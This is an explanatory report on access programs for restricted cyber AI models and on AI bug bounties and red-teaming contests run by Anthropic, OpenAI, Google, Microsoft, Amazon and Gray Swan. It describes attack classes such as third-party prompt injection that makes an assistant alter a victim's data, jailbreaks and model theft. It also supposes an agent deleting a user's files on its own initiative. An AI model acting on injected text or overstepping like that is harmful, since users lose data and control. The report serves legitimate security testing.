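Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, to give selected organizations a model called Claude Mythos Preview. It had decided not to release the model generally because of how well it could find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 outside partners, none of them a bug bounty platform. They include Apple, Microsoft and the security firm CrowdStrike. Anthropic said that more than 40 other organizations also had access, and it offered the partners and these organizations up to $100 million in usage credits.

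Other organizations spent the next two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). In early June, Anthropic expanded access to more than 200 companies and governments. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it would next prioritize essential infrastructure providers, maintainers of critical open-source software, and safety testers.

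HackerOne (2026) announced on July 10 that it had joined, ten days after the US government lifted its export controls on Mythos 5. It didn't explain how Anthropic had selected it. One good reason to select it would be that HackerOne stores reports of flaws its customers haven't fixed yet, so a break-in could expose many companies, including Anthropic. The business relationship between the two companies may also have helped, but there is no direct evidence.

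HackerOne said it would use Mythos 5 only to improve the security of its own infrastructure and products. It ruled out using the model on customers' programs or in AI agents that outsiders use. Its staff therefore couldn't use Mythos 5 to check a report that a researcher had sent to Uber, a HackerOne customer.

### What HackerOne did with the model

HackerOne tested Mythos on its own code for 30 days. Aggarwal, HackerOne's chief product officer, writes in *Project Glasswing* that the first run found a critical flaw. Three code changes, each safe on its own, had together caused it. HackerOne fixed the flaw in under 48 hours. Nobody could have exploited it in the running product at the time, but a later change might have made that possible.

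A few weeks of scanning then produced hundreds of findings, more than the staff could easily check and fix. Aggarwal writes that Mythos found more flaws than earlier models did, and with comparable precision, but gives no figures for either, so we can't tell how many of the hundreds were real. HackerOne also had to watch for scans that covered only part of the code, because their results could look as complete as a full scan's.

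The conclusion that checking findings is now the hard part suits HackerOne, which sells that service. It is probably still right, since open-source maintainers, who don't sell such a service, have the same complaint.

HackerOne also planned to measure how well Mythos could confirm that a flaw was exploitable, rank findings by their effect on a business, and write fixes. These tasks are close to the triage work HackerOne does for customers. HackerOne could use what it learned to design better products without running Mythos on customer data, which would give it an advantage over a platform with no access.

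Neither the announcement nor Aggarwal's account offers researchers the model. Aggarwal does promise that HackerOne won't train generative AI models on their confidential reports.

### The three tiers of October 2026

On October 6, 2026, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into an expanded Cyber Verification Program. The program had previously offered approved security professionals one level of reduced safeguards on some Claude models, but not on Mythos. It now has three tiers, all of which include Mythos. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* describes the change as a merger of the two programs.

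The table follows the program's help page, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals and organizations | Organizations only | Organizations only |
| Main uses | Defensive work, such as analyzing malware and validating flaws | Authorized penetration testing and exploit development | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids |
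| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

The tiers differ in how many cybersecurity requests the safeguards allow. The safeguards on other subjects, such as biology, stay in place for everyone.

Existing Glasswing members go into Specialized Access, the top tier, and don't need new approval for current models. If HackerOne was still a member in October, it moved into that tier. HackerOne might have struggled to get in as a new applicant, because Anthropic now wants evidence that an organization is authorized to test critical systems and can't do its work in the tier below, and testing a company's own website doesn't seem to require that level of access. Anthropic reviews each application in depth with the US government.

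The bottom tier matters more for independent researchers. Since October, bug bounty hunters with a paid Claude plan have been able to apply to Anthropic for access to Mythos without going through HackerOne. Those on the Pro plan must also buy usage credits.

### Whether a bounty record helps

Anthropic lists bug bounty hunters among the intended users of Defense Access but doesn't require a bounty record. Individual applicants verify their identity with a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, describe their security work, and accept the terms.

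Anthropic mentions bounty profiles only in its advice on evidence that speeds up a review, where it tells applicants to check that links to them work and are public. A good HackerOne profile can therefore support an application. Anthropic publishes no minimum reputation, signal or earnings, and doesn't say how much a profile counts.

It also doesn't mention accepting HackerOne's identity check in place of its own, so a researcher who has already shown HackerOne a passport will probably have to show it again.

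Defense Access covers independent bounty research that follows a program's rules, but it may not cover every step of that research. Anthropic lists "vulnerability triage and validation" under Defense Access and puts exploit development and penetration testing under Red Team Access, which individuals can't get. Its own bounty requires a working proof of concept. A simple demonstration may count as validation, but for a complicated flaw, Claude might refuse to help build the required proof.

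A company that wants Red Team Access for its own testers can show that it takes security seriously by having run a paid bug bounty program for at least 12 months. It can also submit a security certificate or the cybersecurity section of its annual report. Anthropic gives this credit for running a bounty, so it benefits a platform's customers rather than its researchers.

Testing firms can apply with a recent CVE credit, in the firm's own name, for finding a flaw. A small firm with one such credit can apply, but a leading researcher with 50 can't apply as an individual. The researcher might get around this by setting up a company and reporting the next flaw in its name, though Anthropic warns that the right evidence doesn't guarantee approval.

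Firms without such a credit or a recognized accreditation need four things, none of which comes from a bounty platform: a business registration at least a year old, public information about their services, two certified testers, and proof of recent work.

Anthropic also considers risks that have little to do with skill. In an October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic lists the chance that a government could force an organization to hand over its access, and says it is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

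### Why HackerOne can't share its access

HackerOne couldn't simply give some of its 25 places in the top tier to its best researchers. Under the current rules, an organization can add only people on the team named in its application. They must use company accounts and devices the organization controls, and the organization must have background checks in place. Even the background-checked researchers in HackerOne Clear are freelancers who usually work on their own computers.

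HackerOne would also need separate approval to use Mythos on its customers' behalf. Anthropic's rules depend on who operates the model and what the customer sees:

- **Managed service.** HackerOne's analysts could use Mythos to check a report for a customer, then send the customer a summary they had reviewed.
- **Constrained product.** HackerOne could build Mythos into a defensive tool that gives customers a fixed kind of result, such as a suggested patch. Customers couldn't give the model instructions or see its raw output.
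- **Unconstrained product.** HackerOne could let people write their own prompts. Anthropic isn't accepting applications for this yet.

Letting researchers use Mythos freely through HackerOne would fall under the last of these, so it isn't currently possible. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that direct access carries the greatest risk, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. Someone who receives only a finished patch has much less opportunity to do that.

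Anthropic lets people use their own approved access on other companies' platforms, such as coding tools built on Claude. If HackerOne offered this, a researcher could use Mythos while logged in to HackerOne. But each researcher would still have to apply to Anthropic, and HackerOne's approval wouldn't be enough.

HackerOne has received access but can't pass it on. Even a wider license to serve customers would let it share only the model's results.

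### OpenAI and the bounty platforms

OpenAI hasn't announced a similar arrangement with Bugcrowd, which hosts its two public bounties. In April, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named the first organizations in its restricted cybersecurity program. They were mostly banks, technology companies and security firms, and none was a bug bounty platform. In June, OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) introduced a program for partners that want to use its models in their own products and services. No bug bounty platform was among the partners shown there, or among the companies named in August in OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026).

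Bugcrowd could have unannounced access. If so, it might use a cyber model to triage reports, but it couldn't give its researchers direct access because OpenAI's partners can't pass that on.

HackerOne, Bugcrowd's rival, is a partner in Patch the Planet, a project that OpenAI funds to find and fix flaws in widely used open-source software. Two HackerOne employees, Sherrets and Singh, write in *Patch the Planet* that HackerOne supplies the system for receiving, triaging and tracking reports. The security firm Trail of Bits does much of the research. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that Trail of Bits engineers used GPT-5.5-Cyber, a restricted model, on 19 projects. They found hundreds of security issues and reviewed each one by hand before sending it to the maintainers.

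It is less clear which models HackerOne can use. OpenAI says that HackerOne and another firm, Calif, will help with triage, disclosure and "additional focused vulnerability discovery efforts". It supplies the project's security researchers with its models, so HackerOne's staff may have some access for the discovery work. Neither company says that these staff have GPT-5.5-Cyber, or that ordinary HackerOne researchers can join the project. Maintainers can apply to have their software included.

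Researchers can apply directly to OpenAI for its restricted models, as they can with Anthropic. The main difference is that OpenAI offers both of its tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, to approved individuals. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) lists identity verification, account security, monitoring, limits on use and legal attestations as controls, but doesn't mention a bounty record.

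OpenAI tested how often its models would complete advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2% with Daybreak Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Daybreak Red, completed 95%. A bounty hunter approved only for the Blue tier would get almost no extra help with these requests, though Blue removes blocks on more routine defensive work.

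## Google's AI bounty, run without an outside platform

Google has run its own bounties since November 2010. It calls each one a Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) and has separate programs for Chrome, Android, cloud services, open-source software and, since October 2025, AI. According to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, the company paid more than 700 researchers over $17 million in 2025, at least 40% more than it paid in 2024.

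Researchers send reports through Google's own form, its security engineers triage them, and a Google panel sets the reward. Outside platforms have only a minor role. In 2024, Google let researchers choose to be paid through Bugcrowd, according to TechRadar's *Google reveals major increase in bug bounty rewards*. Google's sister company Verily had its own bounty on HackerOne.

Because Google runs the bounty itself, newcomers need no score or account on an outside platform. Under its general rules as of February 2025, Google asked for contact details only when it had a reward to pay. It excluded people under sanctions and stopped paying anyone in Russia because of administrative difficulties.

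Researchers also have no outside mediator. The panel may reconsider a reward if it gets new information, but the amount is at its discretion, and Google can cancel the program at any time. Google advises people to test from a separate account because it can't promise to restore an account that its systems disable during testing.

### AI reports in the abuse bounty, 2023 to 2025

Google first offered rewards for AI flaws on October 26, 2023, by extending its existing bounty for abuse risks. An abuse risk is a product feature that people can misuse because it lacks protection. One example in Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* is a feature that lets people check which of their contacts use an app. It is harmless in normal use, but someone could run millions of lookups to build a list for spam. Google's engineers can't just remove the feature, so they have to limit it.

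This was a sensible place to put AI, since many chatbot failures are also misuses of intended features. But Google (2023) kept the scope narrow. It would pay for reports of planted text that changed a victim's account, extraction of private training data, and theft of a confidential model's exact design or weights (the numbers a model learns in training). It excluded jailbreaks, false statements, copyright problems, and harmful uses of AI that were already possible with other tools.

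The reward depended on how likely an attack was and how much harm it could do. By March 2025, Google was paying up to $13,337 for reports of likely, high-impact attacks and giving only public credit for reports of unlikely, low-impact ones.

By October 2025, Google had paid more than $430,000 for reports of AI flaws, or about $215,000 a year. That yearly average is less than 2% of the roughly $12 million it paid for reports of all kinds of flaws in 2024.

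The $430,000 total is hard to reconcile with Google's statement that one invited AI event, in Tokyo in April 2025, led to over $400,000 in rewards. If the total included all of that money, everyone else who reported an AI flaw in those two years would have shared about $30,000. More likely, the two figures count different things, and some of the Tokyo money went to ordinary software flaws in AI products. Either way, a few dozen invited people may have earned a large part of what Google paid for AI flaws.

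### Three product tiers and one panel

On October 6, 2025, Google moved AI bug reports into a separate program. Two of its security managers, Jason Parsons and Zak Bennett, said the scope of the old rewards "wasn't always clear", according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

The new program covers flaws in which interaction with a language model or other generative AI is integral. A login page flaw that lets someone read other people's Gemini chats probably belongs in Google's general program instead.

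Google sorts its products into three tiers, which SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists:

- **Flagship:** AI features in Google Search, the Gemini apps, and core Workspace applications such as Gmail and Drive.
- **Standard:** AI features in AI Studio, the coding agent Jules, and the less central Workspace applications.
- **Other:** AI features elsewhere in Google's products, with some exceptions.

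The program has eight categories of flaw and pays the most for "rogue actions", attacks that change a victim's account or data. Google pays up to $20,000 for one in a flagship product and $15,000 in a standard one. Flaws that let attackers steal sensitive data earn up to $15,000 in flagship and standard products and $10,000 in the third tier. Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000* gives a limit of $5,000 for several other categories, including model theft and helping attackers set up phishing pages.

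Suppose a researcher shows that a stranger's email can make Gemini delete the recipient's calendar. This is a rogue action in a flagship product, so the base reward is up to $20,000. Bonuses for the report's quality and novelty can raise the payment to $30,000, or 1.5 times the base. Under the old abuse table, the same attack would normally have earned no more than $13,337. With the same 1.5 multiplier, a $15,000 flaw in Jules would earn $22,500.

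The panel could also pay less. Under its general rules in early 2025, Google lowered rewards for attacks that needed a lot of help from the victim and halved them for poor reports. If both reductions still applied, a badly written report of a calendar attack that required several unusual clicks would earn less than $10,000.

A single panel now reviews both abuse and security reports and pays the highest amount either reward table allows. If a flaw is worth $5,000 as abuse and $15,000 as a security problem, the researcher gets $15,000. This removes most of the risk of filing under the wrong heading. OpenAI's two teams solve a similar problem by passing reports between their programs.

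### Whether the rewards are high enough

These rewards are low compared with what Google pays for other flaws. In February 2025, it offered $101,010 for a flaw that let an outsider run code on its most sensitive servers. OpenAI's maximum base reward for a security flaw is $100,000, five times the top base reward in Google's AI program.

The $5,000 limit for model theft applies only when interaction with the AI is integral to the theft. Someone who reached the weights by breaking into a server could presumably claim the much larger reward in the general program. On its own, the limit looks especially low, since a leading model's weights could be worth vastly more to a competitor.

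A bounty has to compete with researchers' other work, but it doesn't need to match what a criminal would pay, because most researchers wouldn't sell to one. If a researcher who can earn $100 an hour elsewhere sees a one-in-five chance of winning $5,000, the search is worth about ten hours. That may be enough to test a new feature in Gmail, but it is very little time for a serious attempt to extract a model.

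### Why Google excludes jailbreaks

Google told researchers that a bounty isn't "the right format for addressing content-related issues", which it says include jailbreaks and alignment issues (a model behaving in ways its developer didn't intend). It asks people to report these through each product's feedback function. *How we’re securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) explains that the function records the model version and the user's context, which the safety teams need to diagnose the behavior. The remedy is then long-term training of the whole model.

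The point about records is weak because a bounty can collect them too, as Anthropic's did in 2024. The point about training is stronger, and OpenAI gave much the same reason for excluding jailbreaks from its public bounties.

Still, the feedback function poorly serves someone who has spent weeks on a universal jailbreak. Google's announcement mentions no payment for feedback, and their report may arrive among thousands of complaints about wrong answers.

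Google excludes direct prompt injection, in which users try to override a model's instructions in their own session, because it considers this a content issue. Prompt injection through text that a third party plants to attack someone else can qualify if it changes or leaks the victim's data, as in the calendar example. SecurityWeek, which lists prompt injection as excluded, and TechRadar, which lists it as covered, are therefore both partly right.

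The rule about alignment leaves a gap. If an AI agent deletes a user's files on its own initiative, the user suffers the same harm as in a rogue action. But a report of the deletion would probably earn nothing, because Google describes rogue actions as attacks on a victim and this case has no attacker.

### Who gets invited to bugSWAT

Anyone outside the excluded countries can report to the AI program. Google also holds invite-only hacking events called bugSWAT, including four in 2025.

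| Event | Reports | Rewards | Average per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, Tokyo, April | 70+ | $400,000+ | About $5,700 |
| Cloud, Sunnyvale, June | 130 | $1,600,000 | About $12,300 |
| Las Vegas, August | 77 | $380,000 | About $4,900 |
| AI, Android and Cloud, Mexico City, October | 107 | $566,000 | About $5,300 |

Google paid about $2.9 million in rewards across the events together, or 17% of what it paid that year. The averages probably understate the reward for a successful report, because the counts appear to include every report guests filed.

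Arghire reports in *Google Paid Out $458,000 at Live Hacking Event* that the Mexico City event had 38 guests. They received training and time to attack Google's products. The $458,000 in that title was Google's first count, and the panel probably approved more rewards later. With a total of $566,000, the guests earned an average of about $14,900 each.

*Google's ESCAL8 conference* (Hupa and Keller, 2024) says that Google invites its "top" bug hunters to the bugSWAT at its annual security conference, but gives no minimum score. It is more specific about the hacking competition at the same conference, where any team can enter an online qualifying round and the best eight go to the final. In 2025, more than 250 teams registered.

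HackerOne reveals more about how it chooses guests for its own live events, which have from 30 to more than 100 guests. It publishes the minimum statistics required and the measures it uses to rank people, though it still makes the final decision on whom to invite.

Google has plenty of evidence on which to base its choice. One list on its public leaderboard ranks researchers by how many valid reports they have submitted, what share of their reports were valid, and how severe the reports were. These measures are similar to HackerOne's reputation and signal but cover only work for Google, so a researcher with an outstanding record at OpenAI might not appear on the list.

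Good results at one event may also help at the next. In *We Hacked Google A.I. for $50,000*, Carta (2024) describes working with Joseph Thacker and Justin Gardner at Google's 2023 events on language models. Carta later returned to Las Vegas for another event and won its "MVH" (most valuable hacker) award, according to *We hacked Google’s A.I Gemini and leaked its source code* (2025).

It is less clear whether guests get early access. Google's summaries of the 2023 and 2025 events don't mention unreleased models or features. Two of the targets Google named for 2023, Vertex AI (its service for companies that build with AI) and Wear OS (its software for watches), were already public. Google may still show guests some features before launch, since proven researchers are well qualified to test them. But unlike Anthropic, which advertised access to its unreleased classifiers, Google doesn't advertise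 early access as a benefit of the invitation.

### Lower rewards for Chrome flaws

In 2026, Google faced the same surge of AI-written reports as the platforms. It first responded in March by requiring stronger proof for some reports to its open-source bounty, such as a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz, its automated testing tool. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) describes this as a ban on AI-generated reports, but in the statement it quotes, Google asks only for better proof. Someone who found a real flaw with AI could still report it.

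By early May, Google had cut the standard rewards for flaws in its Chrome browser, and researchers told SecurityWeek that some were a tenth of their previous size. Google also phased out bonuses it had introduced only a year earlier for certain serious Chrome flaws. It kept the reward of up to $250,000 for a complete attack on the browser.

Google raised its top Android reward from $1 million to $1.5 million. To earn it, a researcher must break into the Titan M security chip without the phone's owner doing anything. According to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026), the flaws that allow this kind of attack are particularly difficult for AI to find.

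Google expected its total payments to rise in 2026 despite the cuts. That is possible if AI helps people find many more valid flaws. If the average reward fell by half, for example, total payments would rise if the number of valid reports more than doubled.

Google also changed what it wants in a report. In early 2025, its general program paid 50% extra for reports that explained the cause of a flaw and proposed a fix. For Chrome, it now prefers short reports with "only a reproducer and the necessary artifacts", as quoted in Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*, though it still gives credit for suggested fixes. A long, careful explanation used to suggest that the researcher understood the flaw. Now a chatbot can write one for a flaw that doesn't exist, while a working demonstration is much harder to fake.

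Lower rewards affect who takes part in the Chrome program, even though none of these changes bars anyone. If the reward for a flaw falls from $10,000 to $1,000, a researcher who spends a week finding one by hand may give up, while someone whose AI tools find ten in a week would still earn $10,000.

### The open-source freeze

Google's open-source bounty stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities on October 1, 2026, despite the stricter rules in March. Google cited a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". The program opened in 2022 and covers software that Google gives away, such as the programming language Go. It paid $100 to $31,337 per flaw.

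Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*, says the suspension lasts until 2027. Google has promised only an update in the first quarter of that year, so the freeze could last longer. The suspension is partial, as Google still accepts reports about the supply chain, where attackers could tamper with software before it reaches users, and will process everything it received before October. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, adds that the cloud program may take some of the excluded reports. Researchers can also earn money through Google's Patch Rewards Program by improving the security of its code.

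Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, points out that Google had spent much of the year praising AI for this kind of work. That praise doesn't really contradict the problem of too many reports, because the same tools can find real flaws and invent false ones. Google's own staff can test a finding before they pass it on, while an outsider can submit unchecked findings and leave the testing to Google.

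The freeze is a blunt measure because it treats researchers with a record of valid reports the same as people who report bugs that don't exist. Google could have used its leaderboard to let proven researchers continue. It hasn't said why it didn't, but volunteer maintainers review some of the reports and may have needed immediate relief.

Google's AI bounty was still open in October 2026, when Google was directing researchers to it for flaws in open-source projects closely tied to its AI products. The reward amounts here date from the program's launch a year earlier, and Google may have revised them since, as it did with Chrome's rewards.

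### GitHub's two programs

In July 2026, GitHub split its HackerOne bounty into a public and a private program, sorting researchers by their records. The change followed a flood of AI-generated reports, according to Hale (2026) in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*. Using HackerOne hadn't prevented the flood, but it gave GitHub an existing score it could use to limit newcomers.

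GitHub limits newcomers to four reports, but they can still get into the private program by reporting four medium-severity flaws, as long as every report is valid. Newcomers who find only low-severity flaws need seven, so they must first build up enough signal to send more than four reports.

The public program would pay $1,750 for those seven flaws, while the private one would pay $7,000 for seven more like them. A beginner therefore has good reason to check each finding carefully before using one of the four reports. Someone who sends hundreds of AI-written guesses will reach the limit almost immediately unless they can open new accounts, which HackerOne's identity check makes harder.

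## Amazon, Microsoft and open red-teaming contests

Amazon chooses the participants in its private AI bounty and, unlike GitHub, does not publish a list of qualifying findings. Microsoft invites researchers to an annual event based largely on how much they have earned from the company. The security company Gray Swan lets anyone enter contests that AI developers help pay for.

### Amazon's private bounty for Nova

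In November 2025, Amazon opened a private bounty for some of its AI models and applications, including its Nova models. The program began with a live event at Amazon's Austin office, where professional security researchers worked alongside top university teams from the Nova AI Challenge, an Amazon contest. Amazon planned to invite more researchers and some academic teams to a continuous program in early 2026.

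Participants can earn between $200 and $25,000. Amazon accepts jailbreaks if they have a security impact, and it also seeks reports of ways its models might help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a CBRN weapon. OpenAI and Google exclude most such reports from their public bounties.

Amazon already knew the students' work from a competition on AI that helps people write software, for which it selected ten teams, according to *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (2025). The competition focused on automated red-teaming because manual red-teaming is expensive at scale. The results were good evidence of who understood the security of coding assistants, but little evidence of who could find weaknesses in a model's answers about biology.

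In its announcement, Amazon doesn't specify how many professionals it will accept or the criteria for selecting them. It tells prospective applicants to check the Amazon Science website for updates. CyberScoop notes that, by selecting participants itself, Amazon keeps influence over who gets access to its technology.

It isn't clear that invited participants get special access, since Amazon doesn't mention unreleased models or versions with fewer safeguards. People without an invitation can still report security problems in Amazon's AI applications through its public bounty, which had paid more than $55,000 for over 30 valid AI findings, or roughly $1,800 each.

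HackerOne hosts that public bounty, and Amazon Web Services links to it from its own HackerOne page. Amazon also uses HackerOne to communicate with researchers in its devices bounty. The private AI program probably uses HackerOne too, but Amazon's announcement doesn't name the platform. If so, HackerOne might suggest candidates, but Amazon hasn't indicated that it gave up the final choice.

### How Microsoft turns a ranking into an invitation

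Microsoft's Zero Day Quest has two rounds, an open Research Challenge and then an invite-only hacking event at its campus in Redmond, Washington. (A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.) The first open round ended on January 19, 2025, and the event ended on April 3. The second open round ran from August 4 to October 4, 2025, and the event followed in spring 2026.

The contest covers Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot and the company's cloud services, login systems and some business software. Researchers report through Microsoft's own portal, and the Microsoft Security Response Center decides what each report is worth. As with Google's AI bounty, no outside platform helps decide who takes part.

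Microsoft offered up to 45 places at the 2026 event. Researchers could qualify by being among the top earners in the open round, or by having submitted more than one valid report and received, within the past year, an award for a critical flaw or a "high impact scenario" in cloud or AI.

Under the second route, Microsoft uses its bounty rates to decide whom to admit. During the open round, it added 50% to rewards for critical flaws. High-impact scenarios also earned the bonus in most of the products, but in Copilot only critical flaws did.

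Suppose one researcher finds five less severe Copilot flaws worth $3,000 each, and another finds a single critical flaw in Microsoft's Azure cloud worth $12,000. The Copilot researcher would lead by $15,000 to $12,000 without the bonus, but the bonus raises the Azure researcher's total to $18,000. Microsoft may want this result, since a critical flaw can do more damage than several lesser ones, but the ranking then depends on Microsoft's priorities as well as on skill.

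It also depends on luck, because two months is a short time to find something serious. If a researcher finds one critical flaw every two months on average, and the findings come at random, they will find none in the open round about 37% of the time and none in a whole year about 0.25% of the time. Good researchers who have a bad two months can therefore still qualify through their awards from the past year, and newcomers with no record can qualify through the open round.

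Microsoft doesn't say what happens if more than 45 people qualify. It has full discretion to reject reports. When two people report the same flaw, it pays the first, and pays the second something only if their report adds new information. A researcher could miss a place because of a disputed severity rating or because someone else reported the same flaw first.

### What Microsoft's guests receive

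Microsoft pays for an economy flight, up to $750 within North America and $2,000 from elsewhere, but not for extras such as baggage. Guests earn money only for finding flaws that qualify for a bounty. Rewards in the contest can't exceed $100,000 per flaw, according to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*.

At the 2025 event, guests talked with Microsoft's security teams and competed in capture-the-flag challenges, in which hackers prove they have broken into a system by retrieving hidden text. Microsoft (2025) reported that nearly 100 researchers took training sessions, including one with the company's AI Red Team on finding AI bugs. Microsoft doesn't list early access to products among the benefits. The conversations may be the most useful part of the invitation, since a researcher who understands how Microsoft's engineers designed a service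 has a better idea of where to look for flaws.

Researchers submitted more than 600 reports in the first Zero Day Quest and earned over $1.6 million of a possible $4 million, according to Microsoft's *Zero Day Quest 2025* (2025). In the second, they submitted about 700 reports and earned $2.3 million of a possible $5 million. Participants came from more than 20 countries and found about 80 high-impact flaws, according to Kovacs's *Microsoft Paid Out $2.3 Million at Zero Day Quest 2026 Hacking Contest*. The average payment per report rose from about $2,700 to $3,300, but in both years Microsoft paid less than half of the advertised maximum.

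Kovacs describes these totals as the results of a live contest, but they cover both rounds, according to *Zero Day Quest 2026*, windpress.info's repost of Microsoft's announcement. They therefore don't show whether the invited researchers did better than everyone else, which would be the obvious test of the selection method. Google publishes separate totals for its invited events.

Competition for the 45 places is probably growing. Microsoft paid 562 researchers across all its bounties in the year to June 2026, up from 344 the year before, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* (2026). Average earnings fell from $49,000 to about $35,000, and AI-driven reports rose sharply in the second half of the year. This rise should distort a ranking by earnings less than a ranking by number of reports, because invalid reports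 earn nothing.

### Gray Swan's open contests

Gray Swan tests models for developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In September 2024 it opened its Arena, a website where people compete for prizes by getting AI models to break their rules. Participants can register and start without an invitation or a record on another platform.

From March 8 to April 6, 2025, Gray Swan held a contest on AI agents with the UK AI Security Institute. The institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped pay for it. The agents worked in simulated settings with simulated tools, so a successful attack on a shopping agent, for example, didn't lead to a real purchase. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller contest on prompt injection that Gray Swan held later.

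| | Agent contest, 2025 | Prompt injection contest, results published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About a month | Three weeks |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |

Some of the 22 models in the first contest were unreleased, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by researchers at Gray Swan and the UK institute. People who had only registered on a website therefore got early access to models. Participants in OpenAI's biology bounties don't appear to have had early access.

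Gray Swan made this access less useful by hiding the models' names. Participants could be disqualified for trying to identify the models, so they might have talked to an unreleased one for hours without knowing it. Each model was also set up as a particular agent, which made the access less useful for other work than the API credits Anthropic once gave its testers. Dziemian and colleagues don't mention any unreleased models in the second contest.

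AI judges gave participants immediate verdicts in the agent contest. Participants who disagreed could appeal to human experts from the UK institute and its US counterpart, now called CAISI. Neither institute sells models, so both had less reason than a developer to dismiss an embarrassing result. However, the UK institute sponsored the contest and co-wrote the results as well as judging.

### Who wins the money

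According to Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, half of the $171,800 went to the people with the most "breaks", Gray Swan's word for successful attacks. Gray Swan allotted $45,000 to be shared among all participants in proportion to their breaks, and $5,000 to newcomers, with $100 for each of the first 50 to succeed.

Gray Swan paid participants only once their total earnings reached $100, and carried smaller sums over to later contests. In the organizers' example, 3,000 breaks sharing a $15,000 pool would be worth $5 each, so a participant would need 20 to reach $100. At the pool's limit of 15,000 breaks, each would be worth $1. Many people who succeeded a few times probably received nothing right away.

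Both contests offered an average of about $86 per participant. Developers can get a lot of testing at that price, but only because most participants work for little or nothing.

Dziemian and colleagues also found that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. They looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three different scenarios. They found five such groups, and four of them each came from a single person.

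This supports keeping entry open, provided the organizers couldn't have identified those people beforehand. If one person in 200 has an exceptional talent for this work that doesn't show in their record, a contest with 2,000 random entrants would include about ten such people. A guest list of 45 chosen without knowledge of that talent would have about an 80% chance of including none.

Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, said the best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). A platform that invites people based on the software bugs they have found would probably not have invited a lawyer. This is only one case, and Fredrikson has an interest in attracting more participants.

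### The October 2026 round and the route to private work

On October 20, 2026, Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with its largest contest so far, a prompt injection challenge called IPI Black. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the AI developer Reflection AI put up $300,000 in prizes, and Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios each week through November 2.

Fredrikson said that the public Arena uses only models with safeguards. Gray Swan also runs private arenas for AI developers, sometimes using models without safeguards. It vets participants in the private arenas and has them sign non-disclosure agreements. The public contests therefore don't provide access to restricted models like those SecureBio receives from OpenAI, but they may help someone get into a program that does.

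Gray Swan has made that route more explicit over time. In 2025 it promised the top ten participants optional fast-tracked job interviews with itself and the UK institute. Gray Swan's *Proving Ground* describes weekly challenges that build a public profile and a verified record, and advertises these as a way to get hired for well-paid security work. With the relaunch, Gray Swan added training certificates and a way for top performers to be invited into its own red-teaming group, which tests systems for clients.

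Neither Kahn nor Gray Swan's contest pages give the number of people who have moved from a public contest to private work, or the score they needed. Ten interview places among almost 2,000 participants is about 0.5%, and an interview doesn't guarantee a job. But the interviews are still more of a route to private work than OpenAI's loyalty tiers are known to offer.

Open contests may also be becoming less accessible in practice. Fredrikson said that attacking agents takes much more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did in 2024, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. The Arena's Discord still has about 15,000 members, though he said the community would be shrinking if Gray Swan hadn't worked to keep people interested. He thinks an undergraduate from a nontechnical field could still become fairly competent without years of experience.

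### What each method measures and whom it misses

Amazon's approach is the most flexible because the people choosing participants can consider anything they like. They could invite a biologist who has never reported a bug but knows which answers would be dangerous, which neither Microsoft's ranking nor Gray Swan's leaderboards would reveal. However, Amazon will tend to overlook people it hasn't heard of, and without published criteria, those people can't work out how to get its attention.

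Microsoft ranks people by their recent, paid findings in its own products. Newcomers can do well, and a well-written application doesn't help. But the ranking misses people who did their best work for another company, can't spend two months on research that may pay nothing, or can't get a visa for the trip to Redmond.

It also suits software flaws better than jailbreaks. Reports in the open round needed a severity of at least "important", and Microsoft assigns no severity to harmful content. Someone skilled at getting Copilot to give forbidden answers but who finds no way to steal data with it would probably never rank near the top.

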